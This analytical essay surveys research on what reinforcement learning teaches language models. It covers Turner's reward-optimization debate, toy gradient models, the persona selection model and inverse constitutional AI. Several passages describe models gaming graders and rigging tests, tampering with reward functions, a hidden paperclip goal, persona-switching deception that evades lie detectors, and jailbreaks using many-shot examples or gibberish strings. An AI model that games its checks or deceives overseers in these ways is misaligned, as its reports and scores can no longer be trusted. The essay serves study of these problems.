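In his replies to comments on the essay, Turner says he expects an agent's policy, at least in the early and middle stages of training, to consist of "contextually activated heuristics of varying sophistication", with no single objective that the agent uses in every situation. Some of these heuristics may be simple reflexes, while others may involve planning, such as a drive to bring about a future in which the trash is in the can.

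The coding assistant would then have separate tendencies to read the specification, to look up the values a test expects, and to rerun the tests after a change. Features of the situation would determine how strongly each tendency is activated. With the faulty test for rounding prices, following the specification would conflict with matching the expected values, and small changes to the prompt could determine which one the assistant does. When a user asks for a script to rename photographs, the habits that respond to tests would mostly stay inactive.

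The drives an agent learns can be broad. Turner suggests that training can more easily extend concepts the agent already has. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general. He also expects intelligent agents trained by reinforcement to have some weaker, secondary drives concerned with reward itself, as he thinks people do. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. The dispute is therefore partly about how strong a drive towards reward becomes compared with the others.

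One experiment with language models gives some support to this picture. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to exploit their graders through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers think the models acquired a wide range of context-specific hacking strategies and a slight drive to prefer them to honest attempts. The models sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but the behaviour generalised little beyond seeking success where it was fairly easy to get.

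This account is too flexible to test unless the drives can be identified before observing the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Otherwise, if an agent behaves differently in two situations, one can always suppose that different drives were active. The hypothesis that the agent pursues reward is easier to refute, because it predicts that behaviour in many unrelated situations will change together when the agent's beliefs about its grader change.

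### Agents that do aim at reward

Some agents are built to pursue reward. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, simulates possible continuations of a game before each move. In each simulation it favours moves with a high estimated value and gives a bonus to moves it has explored little. It estimates value from predicted and simulated wins and losses. A simpler program samples many replies from a language model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. In both cases, changing the reward function would change the choice without retraining the network that proposes moves or replies. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans for reward, would seize control of its reward signal, but he doubts that any system people actually train approaches AIXI in the limit.

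Some theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate of how good each state is and repeatedly passes the value of a rewarding state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the far side of the world gave an enormous reward, an agent following these estimates would eventually cross the world to take it. Turner replies that such results don't carry over to real-world agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A capable agent would avoid exploring some actions, including those that would make it an addict.

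A more serious reply from critics is that a model-free method can train a network that itself learns from reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. If the network has no memory, it learns to press left and keeps pressing left after someone swaps the levers. Now suppose the levers swap many times during training, and the network has a memory and takes its recent rewards as input. Training can then produce a network that switches levers after a few failures, even with its parameters frozen. The training method did no planning and had no model of the levers, but the network it produced keeps track of which lever gives reward. Turner's restriction to model-free training therefore rules out less than it seems to. Still, the example doesn't settle whether the network is a reward optimizer in his sense, because getting reward is the whole task and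 the network never has to choose between reward and the task.

Some of these critics add that Turner's claim covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, which includes neither people nor language models. As a description of training methods, this is wrong about many language models, which are trained with model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, Proximal Policy Optimization and GRPO. The criticism is more convincing as a claim about the trained network, because a language model begins reinforcement learning with extensive knowledge of the world, including graders, and can write out plans before it acts. The update rule neither guarantees nor prevents planning for reward.

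*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* offers a narrower version of Turner's claim, that a policy trained with current methods doesn't necessarily act to maximise the reward function. This version is hard to deny, but it no longer supports a prediction about any particular model. Turner's original essay made the stronger prediction that trained agents would not mainly pursue reward.

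### Reward-seeking without hacking, and hacking without reward-seeking

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from models that cheat. This evidence is easy to misread because, as Højmark and colleagues stress, cheating and pursuing reward don't imply each other. A narrow habit of skipping difficult tests is enough to produce reward hacking, as their earlier example showed, and a reward-seeker may never cheat if it believes that its grader rewards honest work. The coding assistant could therefore cheat, pursue reward, do both, or do neither.

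| | Exploits a flaw in the grader | Writes sound code |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on beliefs about the grader | Infers that the checker compares only printed output, and prints the expected values | Expects a reviewer to inspect the code, and writes it carefully for that reason |
| Doesn't consider the grader | Skips difficult tests out of habit | Follows the specification out of habit |

The two kinds of assistant that write sound code would be indistinguishable in training while the reviewer kept checking, but they could behave differently if the reviewer stopped. A low rate of cheating is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't seeking reward, though Højmark and colleagues expect models with sophisticated, general hacks to be reward-seekers more often than other models.

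The term "reward hacking" has more than one meaning. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly, from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task in its prompt. OpenAI's goblins are an example of only the first, because the model wasn't cheating at any task a user had set. A deployed model that rigs a test for a user is gaming the task, even though no one is computing a reward.

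Reward-seekers can also differ in why they seek reward. The definition from Højmark and colleagues deliberately includes both models that value a grader's approval for its own sake and models that use approval to protect some other goal. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* illustrates the second kind with a human captive whom alien scientists are training to predict their texts. After every wrong answer, the scientists operate on the captive's brain to make the right one more likely. The captive notices that the answers are in view and copies them. The captive doesn't care about the score and only wants the operations to stop.

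*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that asking the model it studied did not separate these motives. When a question touched on reward, the model almost always reasoned at great length about the real purpose of the test and guessed at what the testers wanted it to think they wanted. The resulting text would support nearly any interpretation.

### Turner's defence against the evidence of hacking

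Language models began to exploit their graders often enough that people asked Turner whether this refuted his claim. He argued in a later essay that it did not, because his claim was about agents that pursue the reward signal itself, for instance by overwriting their reward function so that it always returns the maximum. Researchers have mostly observed specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce highly rated output. For example, a model might write the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem, without changing the program that turns test results into a reward.

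Turner cites as direct evidence an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards modifying its own reward function, which Claude did in far fewer than 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. He also does not accept a model's written reasoning as proof that it values reward. When a model writes about getting a higher reward, the phrase may only mean doing well, or may be a way of talking picked up in pretraining. The model may also pursue reward as a means to something else.

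This defence succeeds against one inference, that a model which cheats must value reward for its own sake. Training strengthens a successful hack whether or not the model represents reward.

The defence fits less well with Turner's own 2022 definition, under which a reward optimizer reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward, and needs no internal representation of reward. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its program gets the reward without doing the task. If it did this reliably, even when it could have solved the task honestly for less reward, it would seem to qualify without altering the reward function. Turner's later predictions also require the model to interfere with the reward signal itself, which makes the claim clearer but also easier to defend. Present models fall outside the original definition mainly because their cheating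 is inconsistent and depends on context.

The tampering result is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model almost never edits its reward function, training has almost no tampering to reinforce. The low rate is consistent with an agent that acts from habit, but equally consistent with a reward-seeker that has found easier ways to score or expects to be penalized for tampering.

Turner used to argue that an agent would have to start pursuing reward early in training, before it could know what reward was. He has since moved towards his critics and dropped this argument, because language models know about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may also have learned from pretraining that clever AI systems try to maximise reward, and may then act out that stereotype. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that, across varied tasks, chooses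 reward over task completion more than 70 per cent of the time and interferes with the reward signal to get it. That prediction could hold even if many models base their behaviour on what they think a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues found this tendency increasing during one OpenAI training run.

### Whether training selects for reward-seeking

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raises a different objection in a comment on Turner's original essay. If a model understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the pursuit of reward over time. If 2 per cent of the coding assistant's tests are wrong, a model that always does the task as specified can pass at most 98 per cent of the time, while one that works out what each test accepts can pass every time. Christiano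 considers it an extremely strong assumption that reward and task completion would never diverge.

Turner's essay had anticipated the argument that training on reward selects for agents that seek reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, he points out, but produced people who care about friends and food and rarely about fitness itself. Selection for reward also selects for everything that correlates with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek the goal or red objects just as much as agents that seek reward.

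This reply depends on how exact the correlation is. In another comment, Lukas Finnveden argues that if the reward always deviates slightly from any other plausible target, a model can nearly always do a little better by reasoning about what will get the highest reward. However, a model can gain reward from faulty tests by following the rule "make the tests pass", without thinking about a grader. An imperfect reward therefore doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over pursuing a good proxy.

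When two motives earn exactly the same, their initial frequency can matter a great deal. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a policy that gives each way of thinking i a probability πᵢ, governed by an adjustable score θᵢ. With r̄ as the average reward, a small training step changes each score in proportion to

πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose a model completes a task from a wish to help 6 per cent of the time and from a wish for reward 4 per cent of the time, earning 1 either way. It fails the other 90 per cent of the time and earns 0. The average reward is 0.1, so the scores of the two successful motives rise in proportion to 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 and 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. The more common motive gains more, and its lead keeps growing. The optimum under a KL penalty would have kept their ratio at 3 to 2.

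With small samples, luck in the first few steps can reverse the order. The result also depends on the mathematical form of the policy, and Geodesic doesn't present it as proof that language models behave this way. A motive that earns more reward can overtake one that started ahead of it. In one of Geodesic's simulations, honest work succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a hack always succeeds. Honest work has a head start, so the model learns it first, but the hack takes over with enough further training.

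The strongest reason to expect reward-seeking is that a model trains on many tasks with different graders. "Make the tests pass" doesn't help with an essay, and a habit learned from essays doesn't help in a maze, but "find out what earns reward here" could help with all three. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour such widely applicable patterns because it reinforces them in more circumstances. Turner similarly concedes in his essay that, with a broad curriculum, many tasks may jointly reinforce thinking about reward, while each reinforces its own specialised habits only narrowly. He adds that the same training selects just as strongly for simply doing the rewarded activities.

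### A toy model of diverse training

The blog post *Physics of RL* turns this argument into a small mathematical model. On each attempt at a task, the language model either reasons about reward or doesn't. Let p be the probability that it does, s its chance of success when it does (the reward-seeking skill), and l its chance of success when it doesn't (the local skill). Its expected reward is

R = p s + (1 − p) l

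All three quantities have to stay between 0 and 1, so each is a sigmoid of a variable that training can adjust freely: p = σ(a), s = σ(u) and l = σ(v), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The slope of this function is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). Differentiating R gives the push that reward exerts on each variable:

∂R/∂a = p(1 − p)(s − l)

∂R/∂u = p s(1 − s)

∂R/∂v = (1 − p) l(1 − l)

Reasoning about reward becomes more common only while it works better than the alternative (s > l). Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. A rare strategy is therefore at a disadvantage, because training seldom selects it and seldom improves it.

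Suppose reward-seeking reasoning is rare (p = 0.01) but starts out somewhat more effective than the local skill (s = 0.6, l = 0.5). The push on a is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.00099, and the push on v is 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475, 250 times as large. The push on u is 0.0024. If training follows these gradients in small steps, the local skill reaches 0.6 when p has risen only from 1 per cent to about 1.0008 per cent. From then on, reward-seeking is less effective, and training makes it rarer.

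Now suppose there are many environments, and the tendency to reason about reward is common to all of them while each has its own local skill. With N environments, the shared variable a receives N pushes and each local skill still receives one. Their initial rates are equal when

N = l(1 − l) / (p(s − l)) = 0.25 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 250

If p starts at 0.001 instead, the number is 2,500. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to keep up.

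Equal initial rates aren't enough for reward-seeking to take over. If each environment also needs its own reward-seeking skill, then with 250 environments p reaches only about 1.25 per cent before the local skills catch up and the trend reverses. Reward-seeking would need more than a thousand environments to become the main strategy. If the skill is instead shared across environments, the push on u starts at 250 × 0.0024 = 0.6, more than twice the push on each local skill, so reward-seeking stays ahead and soon takes over. The result therefore depends heavily on whether skill at working out what one grader rewards carries over to other graders.

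*Physics of RL* uses a more general version, in which improvement in one environment carries over partly to others, and more to similar ones. It also allows some skills to be easier to learn than others, so reward-seeking can win even without an initial advantage if the model gets better at it quickly. The simulations used up to 10,000 environments and randomly varied starting points, and assumed that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. Under those assumptions, greater diversity led to more reward-seeking. The number of environments reward-seeking needed to win rose as its initial probability fell, roughly following a straight line on a log-log plot. The post adjusted the distances between environments to keep these numbers in a convenient range, so only the slopes of the lines are informative. The figure of 250 likewise depends on the chosen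 starting values and is not an estimate for any real model.

The post is frank that many of its assumptions may be unrealistic:

- Every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and a single number measures the tendency in each environment.
- Better local skill doesn't make reward-seeking attempts more successful, or the reverse.
- Contributions from different environments simply add up.
- Training covers all environments at the same time.
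- Either strategy could eventually reach a perfect score.

The separation of skills is the least plausible of these for a coding assistant. An assistant that has worked out what its grader rewards still has to write the program, so general improvements in programming would raise s as well as l. According to *Physics of RL*, including this effect would make reward-seeking easier to reach. Other omissions have the opposite effect, and including them would make it harder to reach. For example, one reader points out that the paper's model ignores the tokens used in reasoning about the grader, which could have been used on the task.

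The same reader observes that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. This objection affects the whole argument from diversity, because careful reading, debugging and checking one's own work are useful in many environments without any thought of a grader. If the local skill is shared across environments in the same way as the tendency to reason about reward, training's push towards it also grows N-fold, and the ratio stays at 250 however many environments there are. Diverse training then favours general skills of all kinds, and reward-seeking increases relative to ordinary competence only to the extent that it transfers better.

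*Physics of RL* warns against taking its details too seriously and proposes a way to test them. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward helps, fine-tune a language model to reason this way some of the time, and then train it on each environment separately. They could measure how well the reasoning about reward and the other learned skills each carry over to environments outside the training. Training on larger and larger sets of environments would then show whether the starting frequency that reward-seeking needs to win falls as the number of environments grows. This is hard to test with an existing training run, because developers usually change the variety of tasks, their difficulty and the total amount of training together.

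## The view that feedback selects a character

A language model can already imitate a great many people before anyone grades its answers, and feedback may mostly determine which of them it imitates when it answers a user. Habits and reward-seeking, by contrast, would have to be built by training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this view at length on the alignment blog of Anthropic, which develops Claude. Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not present the idea as new, since others had discussed it since at least 2022.

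Their argument starts from what it takes to predict text. In one of their examples, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Pretraining on billions of pages therefore teaches it to simulate many personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, as long as the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour.

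The forum version of the post, *the persona selection model*, states the theory more formally. Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over characters, including many candidates for the Assistant, the character who replies to the user in a chat. Each later training example serves as evidence, shifting weight towards candidates who would probably have given the answer in the example and away from those who would probably have answered differently. The theory predicts that the finished system will do what the Assistant, as the trained model represents it, would do.

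Training narrows this distribution without reducing it to one fixed character, so the conversation can still shift it. Marks and colleagues explain some jailbreaks this way. If a prompt contains many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, the model has overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies. In the older "simulator" picture, the prompt determined which characters appeared. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that the newer theory makes the Assistant a privileged persona, which should make behaviour more consistent within and across conversations.

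### Inferring a character from an answer

Suppose the model starts with two candidates for the Assistant, a malicious one with a weight of 0.02 and a decent one with a weight of 0.98. A training example then shows the Assistant putting a security hole into a user's program without being asked. Say that the malicious character would do this with probability 0.5 and the decent one, by mistake, with probability 0.005. By Bayes's rule, the malicious character's new weight is

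(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.005) = 0.01 / 0.0149 ≈ 0.67

Suppose instead that the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. Both characters would probably comply, the malicious one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8. The malicious character's weight is then 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.784) ≈ 0.022, almost the same as its starting weight of 0.02. Even if the code is identical in the two examples, it is strong evidence of malice only when the user didn't ask for it.

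A malicious character also has attitudes that have nothing to do with programming. The theory can therefore explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code makes it produce hostile responses in unrelated conversations. It can also explain why inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the insecure code to the training prompts, prevents most of this hostility.

The arithmetic gives the direction of the change much better than its size. A second unrequested security hole would raise the malicious character's weight to about 0.995, and thousands of them would leave no doubt that the character is malicious. But in the comments on *the persona selection model*, one of its three writers acknowledges that broadly malicious behaviour remains quite rare in models trained this way. Gradient descent evidently doesn't weight each example as strict Bayesian inference would.

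### Evidence from behaviour

If the theory is right, assistants should resemble the people and machines in their training text even in ways nobody trained them to. Marks and colleagues give several examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did, so training for good play probably didn't teach it to express panic.

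Phrases such as "our ancestors" are weak evidence, since a model could copy them from human text without simulating anyone. The blazer is harder to explain as a stock phrase, because it is the sort of detail a writer would invent for a shopkeeper.

Models also seem to take character traits from fictional machines. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard goal of a dangerous AI in thought experiments. They find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal. But their prompt supplied the idea of a secret, so the result shows where the model gets missing details about an AI character. It doesn't show that Claude ordinarily has this goal.

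Further evidence is that models can learn behaviour from descriptions. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations. A model that had only accumulated rewarded habits would have had no habit to use here. If training changes a model's beliefs about a character, a description should work as well as an example.

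### Evidence from inside the network

The theory also predicts that a trained assistant will reuse representations from pretraining. Researchers look for these with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on the assistant built from it. Marks and colleagues describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it processes stories about people who face one. Another feature, in Claude Opus 4.5, responds both to characters who conceal their thoughts and to the model's own failure to disclose information it has.

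Some of these features respond to people being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic in ordinary text. When researchers artificially increased these features, the Assistant showed the same traits.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the characters more directly. The researchers instructed models to play many roles, recorded their internal activity and located the Assistant among them. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B gradually moved away from the Assistant's position. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant lies close to helpful, professional human types, and base models already contain the Assistant axis. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion. Simple classifiers could detect emotional content in the internal activity of base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, though later training rearranged how the models represented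 it.

These results are good evidence that the Assistant is made largely from features the model learned in pretraining. They are weaker evidence that training selects a whole character, because separate habits could use the same features. Marks and colleagues also warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers find a disproportionate number of inherited features because these may be easier to interpret than new ones. Some features exist only in the trained assistants (under 1 per cent of features in one study), and these often concern behaviour such as refusal.

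### Behaviour that no person would show

Assistants also behave in ways that resemble no human character. Models with advanced mathematical ability have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning but told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Researchers have found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests.

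Marks and colleagues answer that the model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. They compare it with a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. The line would stop being an attempt at the character only if it served some other purpose, such as a coded message to readers. In the same analogy, they compare the gibberish strings to getting the novelist drunk. They suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 had two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, as someone who says "no" to apparent trick questions and as someone who knows arithmetic.

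This defence is reasonable for simple errors of ability, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour is taken as support and any other behaviour can be blamed on the network portraying the character badly. An independent test of ability would help. If the same network can write a story in which a schoolteacher gets the sum right, inability is a poor explanation for the Assistant getting it wrong.

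### Critics of the evidence

A critic in the comments on *the persona selection model* objects that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, and very few are malicious. If training on such code had left models harmless, supporters could have said that the model had correctly inferred an incompetent but well-meaning programmer.

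The strength of this objection depends most on base rates at first, but after many examples it depends mainly on which character writes insecure code more often. Adding a careless character to the example shows this. In this version, the malicious character starts with a weight of 0.02, the careless one with 0.20 and the competent one with 0.78, and their probabilities of writing the security hole are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.005. One example raises the malicious character to about 0.29 and the careless one to 0.59. After two, the malicious character leads with 0.71. But if the careless character were as likely to write such code as the malicious one, no number of examples could raise the malicious character above about 0.09.

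One of the three writers replied that the training examples look worse than ordinary carelessness. The model fills in only a few lines of each program, and those lines always contain a vulnerability. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples give every user full access to a file for no reason. The critic had already pointed out that real programmers do this to make error messages go away.

The same reply concedes that a null result wouldn't have been strong evidence against the theory, but the actual result can still be strong evidence for it. If emergent misalignment had a probability of 20 per cent under the theory and 2 per cent otherwise, observing it would multiply the odds of the theory by 10, while not observing it would multiply them by about 0.8. But a theory that gives a result only a 20 per cent chance has not predicted it, so the critic is right to ask for surprising predictions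 made in advance. He admits that it is harder to explain away another case, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century.

Another commenter asks how selection can explain anything new. No character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling tools, and Bayes's rule can't raise a probability from zero. Marks and colleagues say that training refines the Assistant as well as selecting it, so the model learns that the Assistant knows the format. This is plausible, but if training can add a skill to the character, it could presumably add a disposition too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises a related worry, that later training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers and may give it a mix of values nobody intended.

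### Learning from stories about other people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests how far the Assistant resembles other characters by training models on short stories that contain only humans. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of these stories, the helper is insulted and then gives subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. When the training set had no such stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9 per cent.

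Preferences also transferred. In another set of stories, helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. The researchers then asked Kimi K2.6 to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet task 66 per cent of the time after stories about helpers who liked the work, 43 per cent after neutral stories, and 16 per cent after stories about helpers who disliked it.

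The Assistant learned more from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters had one verbal quirk and dismissive characters another, it adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 per cent. Instructing the model to be dismissive reversed the preference. The Assistant also adopted quirks from helpers with links to elite universities, even ones as small as a logo on a cup, 49.6 per cent of the time, against 21.7 per cent for other universities. The researchers had generated both sets of stories in the same way and filled in the names afterwards.

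These results support the claim that models represent the Assistant much as they represent human characters. They fit less well with the idea that feedback selects a character. In the formal statement, an example is evidence about the Assistant because the Assistant gave that answer, but here its only answer was a story about other people. Also, one of the quirks, a sudden remark about bees, isn't a trait of any familiar type of person. *Story Imprinting* instead suggests that the model learns to produce a certain behaviour after a certain internal state, and repeats it whenever a similar state occurs. On this reading, training changed what helpful characters do, and the Assistant changed because it is one of them.

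### Whether anything besides the character drives behaviour

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. One extreme view is the popular image of the model as a shoggoth, an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while this serves them. The opposite extreme is that the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and all the goals belong to the simulated character.

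There are several possibilities in between. Training might add a simple router that switches between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system as a whole deceives the user even though neither character lies, so a search for signs of lying could miss the deception. Another commenter proposes testing this by checking whether a detector trained on an Assistant's lies also catches deception by switching characters. The model might also simulate an actor who plays the Assistant, or a story in which a helpful assistant is later corrupted.

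Two arguments support this view. First, if later training mostly draws out existing abilities, it has little opportunity to create a separate agent. Second, simulated people already pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances, so gradient descent can probably adapt one more easily than it can build new machinery, just as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. The evidence for the first argument is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

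Outside the chat format, trained models mostly behave like base models. Given a request for a poem about cats without that format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook's file. But Marks and colleagues found an exception. They wrote a message in which a user promised to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and to ask for help with poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. When the message broke off just before the result, Claude continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 variants, the trained model gave a higher probability to the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50 per cent.

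This counts against the model being a pure simulator, because we wouldn't expect a pure simulator to make a user's coin land the way the Assistant would like. It doesn't show that there is a hidden agent, because the Assistant's traits may have spread to other text the model writes.

### Heavier reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters, as programs that learned chess and Go from scratch have shown. Marks and colleagues accept that much more reinforcement learning could make assistants less like personas. In their experience, the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when the amount of this training grew substantially, but they report no measurements.

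Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They tested how well models predict individual people's responses in psychology experiments, using about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants. Training after pretraining made the predictions worse in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the drop grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

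The trend would appear if heavier training moved models away from human characters. But it would also appear if training selected a very unusual human character, such as a careful expert who makes fewer of the mistakes that ordinary participants make. Further training also does not always have this effect, since a model fine-tuned on human responses became better at predicting people in new experiments.

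A commenter on *the persona selection model* expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the character gradually. He quotes *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an assistant starts out honest, but training for results slowly changes what it counts as honest. Goals it first pursued to be helpful, such as gathering resources, become goals in themselves. One of the post's writers replies by comparing the outcome to a mammal's forelimb, which has an ancestral structure but may look nothing like the ancestor's. If this is right, the character view best describes lightly trained models, and the account of reinforced drives becomes more accurate as training continues.

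### Characters as short rules

The character view and the summary view both treat feedback as evidence, and the arithmetic is the same. Recording an event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. In the example with two characters, naming the malicious character takes 5.6 bits and recording the insecure code it wrote takes 1 bit, for a total of 6.6. Naming the decent character takes only 0.03 bits, but recording the code takes 7.6 because that character is so unlikely to write it, for a total of about 7.7. The description that uses the malicious character is about one bit shorter, which corresponds to that character's new odds of roughly 2 to 1.

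On this view, the hypotheses being compared are characters rather than short rules. A short rule about programming needn't imply anything about a business plan, whereas a character has opinions on both. If one character writes all the replies, a grade on any of them is evidence about the rest. This provides a link between prompts that is missing from the Bayesian reading of KL-penalised training, where the optimum for one prompt is independent of the optimum for another.

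The coding assistant might earn reward for rounding prices down to satisfy a faulty test. If a conscientious engineer has a weight of 0.90 and would silently round down 5 per cent of the time, while a corner-cutter has a weight of 0.10 and would do so 60 per cent of the time, one rewarded reply raises the corner-cutter's weight to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045) ≈ 0.57. A summary of this feedback would teach the assistant only that tests decide the grade, but treating the feedback as evidence of character also makes the assistant more likely to flatter the owner of the business plan.

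If the assistant has a character, its responses in different situations would change together when its traits change. The pursuit of reward would also make them change together, but in response to changes in the assistant's beliefs about the grader. The table compares the predictions of the four views for an assistant trained on programming tasks with mostly sound tests.

| View | Script to rename photographs, with no tests | Price rounding with a faulty test | Business plan with a wrong sales figure |
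|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of feedback | Careful work if the shortest rule concerns the task; no clear prediction if it concerns tests | Rounds down if enough training tests were wrong to make "pass the tests" the better summary | No clear prediction, because the grades covered only programs |
| Reinforced habits | Uses its general coding habits, while those tied to tests stay mostly inactive | Depends on which habit the prompt triggers more strongly, so small changes in wording matter | Coding habits have little effect, so it comments much as it did before this training |
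| Pursuit of reward | Careful if it believes someone will grade the script; otherwise uncertain | Rounds down if it believes the tests are the grader | Praises the plan if it believes graders like praise |
| Character | Tries the script on a copy first, as a conscientious engineer might | Rounds to the nearest penny and reports the faulty test | Points out the error; a corner-cutter would be more likely to let it pass |

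## Whether a short statement can capture what a model has learned

If a disposition is a compressed summary of feedback, a one-page description of it should reproduce most of the grades and predict most of what the trained model does. A description could do one without the other. Short principles might describe people's judgements well even though the model trained on those judgements learned something else, or the model might follow a simple rule that fits its messy training data badly.

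### Principles extracted from preferences

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train on its judgements. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process. They start with pairs of answers and a record of which answer people chose, then look for a constitution, limited to a fixed number of principles, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible.

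A language model first proposes principles to explain the choice in one pair of outputs at a time, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs. The program drops principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and ranks the others by how many more choices they predict correctly than incorrectly. When Findeis and colleagues left out the testing and filtering, performance fell on every dataset.

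The method worked well on 30 invented pairs that followed three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry, and often produced constitutions close to those rules. Real judgements were more difficult. AlpacaEval contains 648 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. GPT-4o already agreed with most of these judgements without any principles, so a constitution had little room to help. To create a harder test, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label, extracted principles from 65 pairs and tried them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 66 per cent of the reversed labels with the principles and 27 per cent without them. When they used all 648 pairs, half of them for testing, the figures were 61 and 34 per cent.

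The text clearly gave GPT-4o some new information about the feedback, but not much. GPT-4o's usual judgements matched 27 per cent of the reversed labels, so the instruction "reverse your usual judgement" would have matched 73 per cent and done better than the constitution, if GPT-4o had been able to follow it. In terms of description length, a rule that is right 66 per cent of the time saves only about 0.08 bits per judgement. A ten-word principle, at perhaps 10 bits a word, would need about 1,300 judgements to save as many bits as it takes to state.

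The result also depends on which model reads the constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the principles that helped GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude models did better with them than GPT-3.5-Turbo, though still with some loss in performance. A constitution reproduces feedback only when combined with a model that interprets it, and much of the content comes from that model's existing standard for a good answer.

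Findeis and colleagues also wrote separate constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Each constitution improved agreement with its own user's choices but did not transfer well to the other user's. This is weak evidence of compression, because the users had made only 9 and 12 choices, each constitution had three principles, and there were no further choices to test them on.

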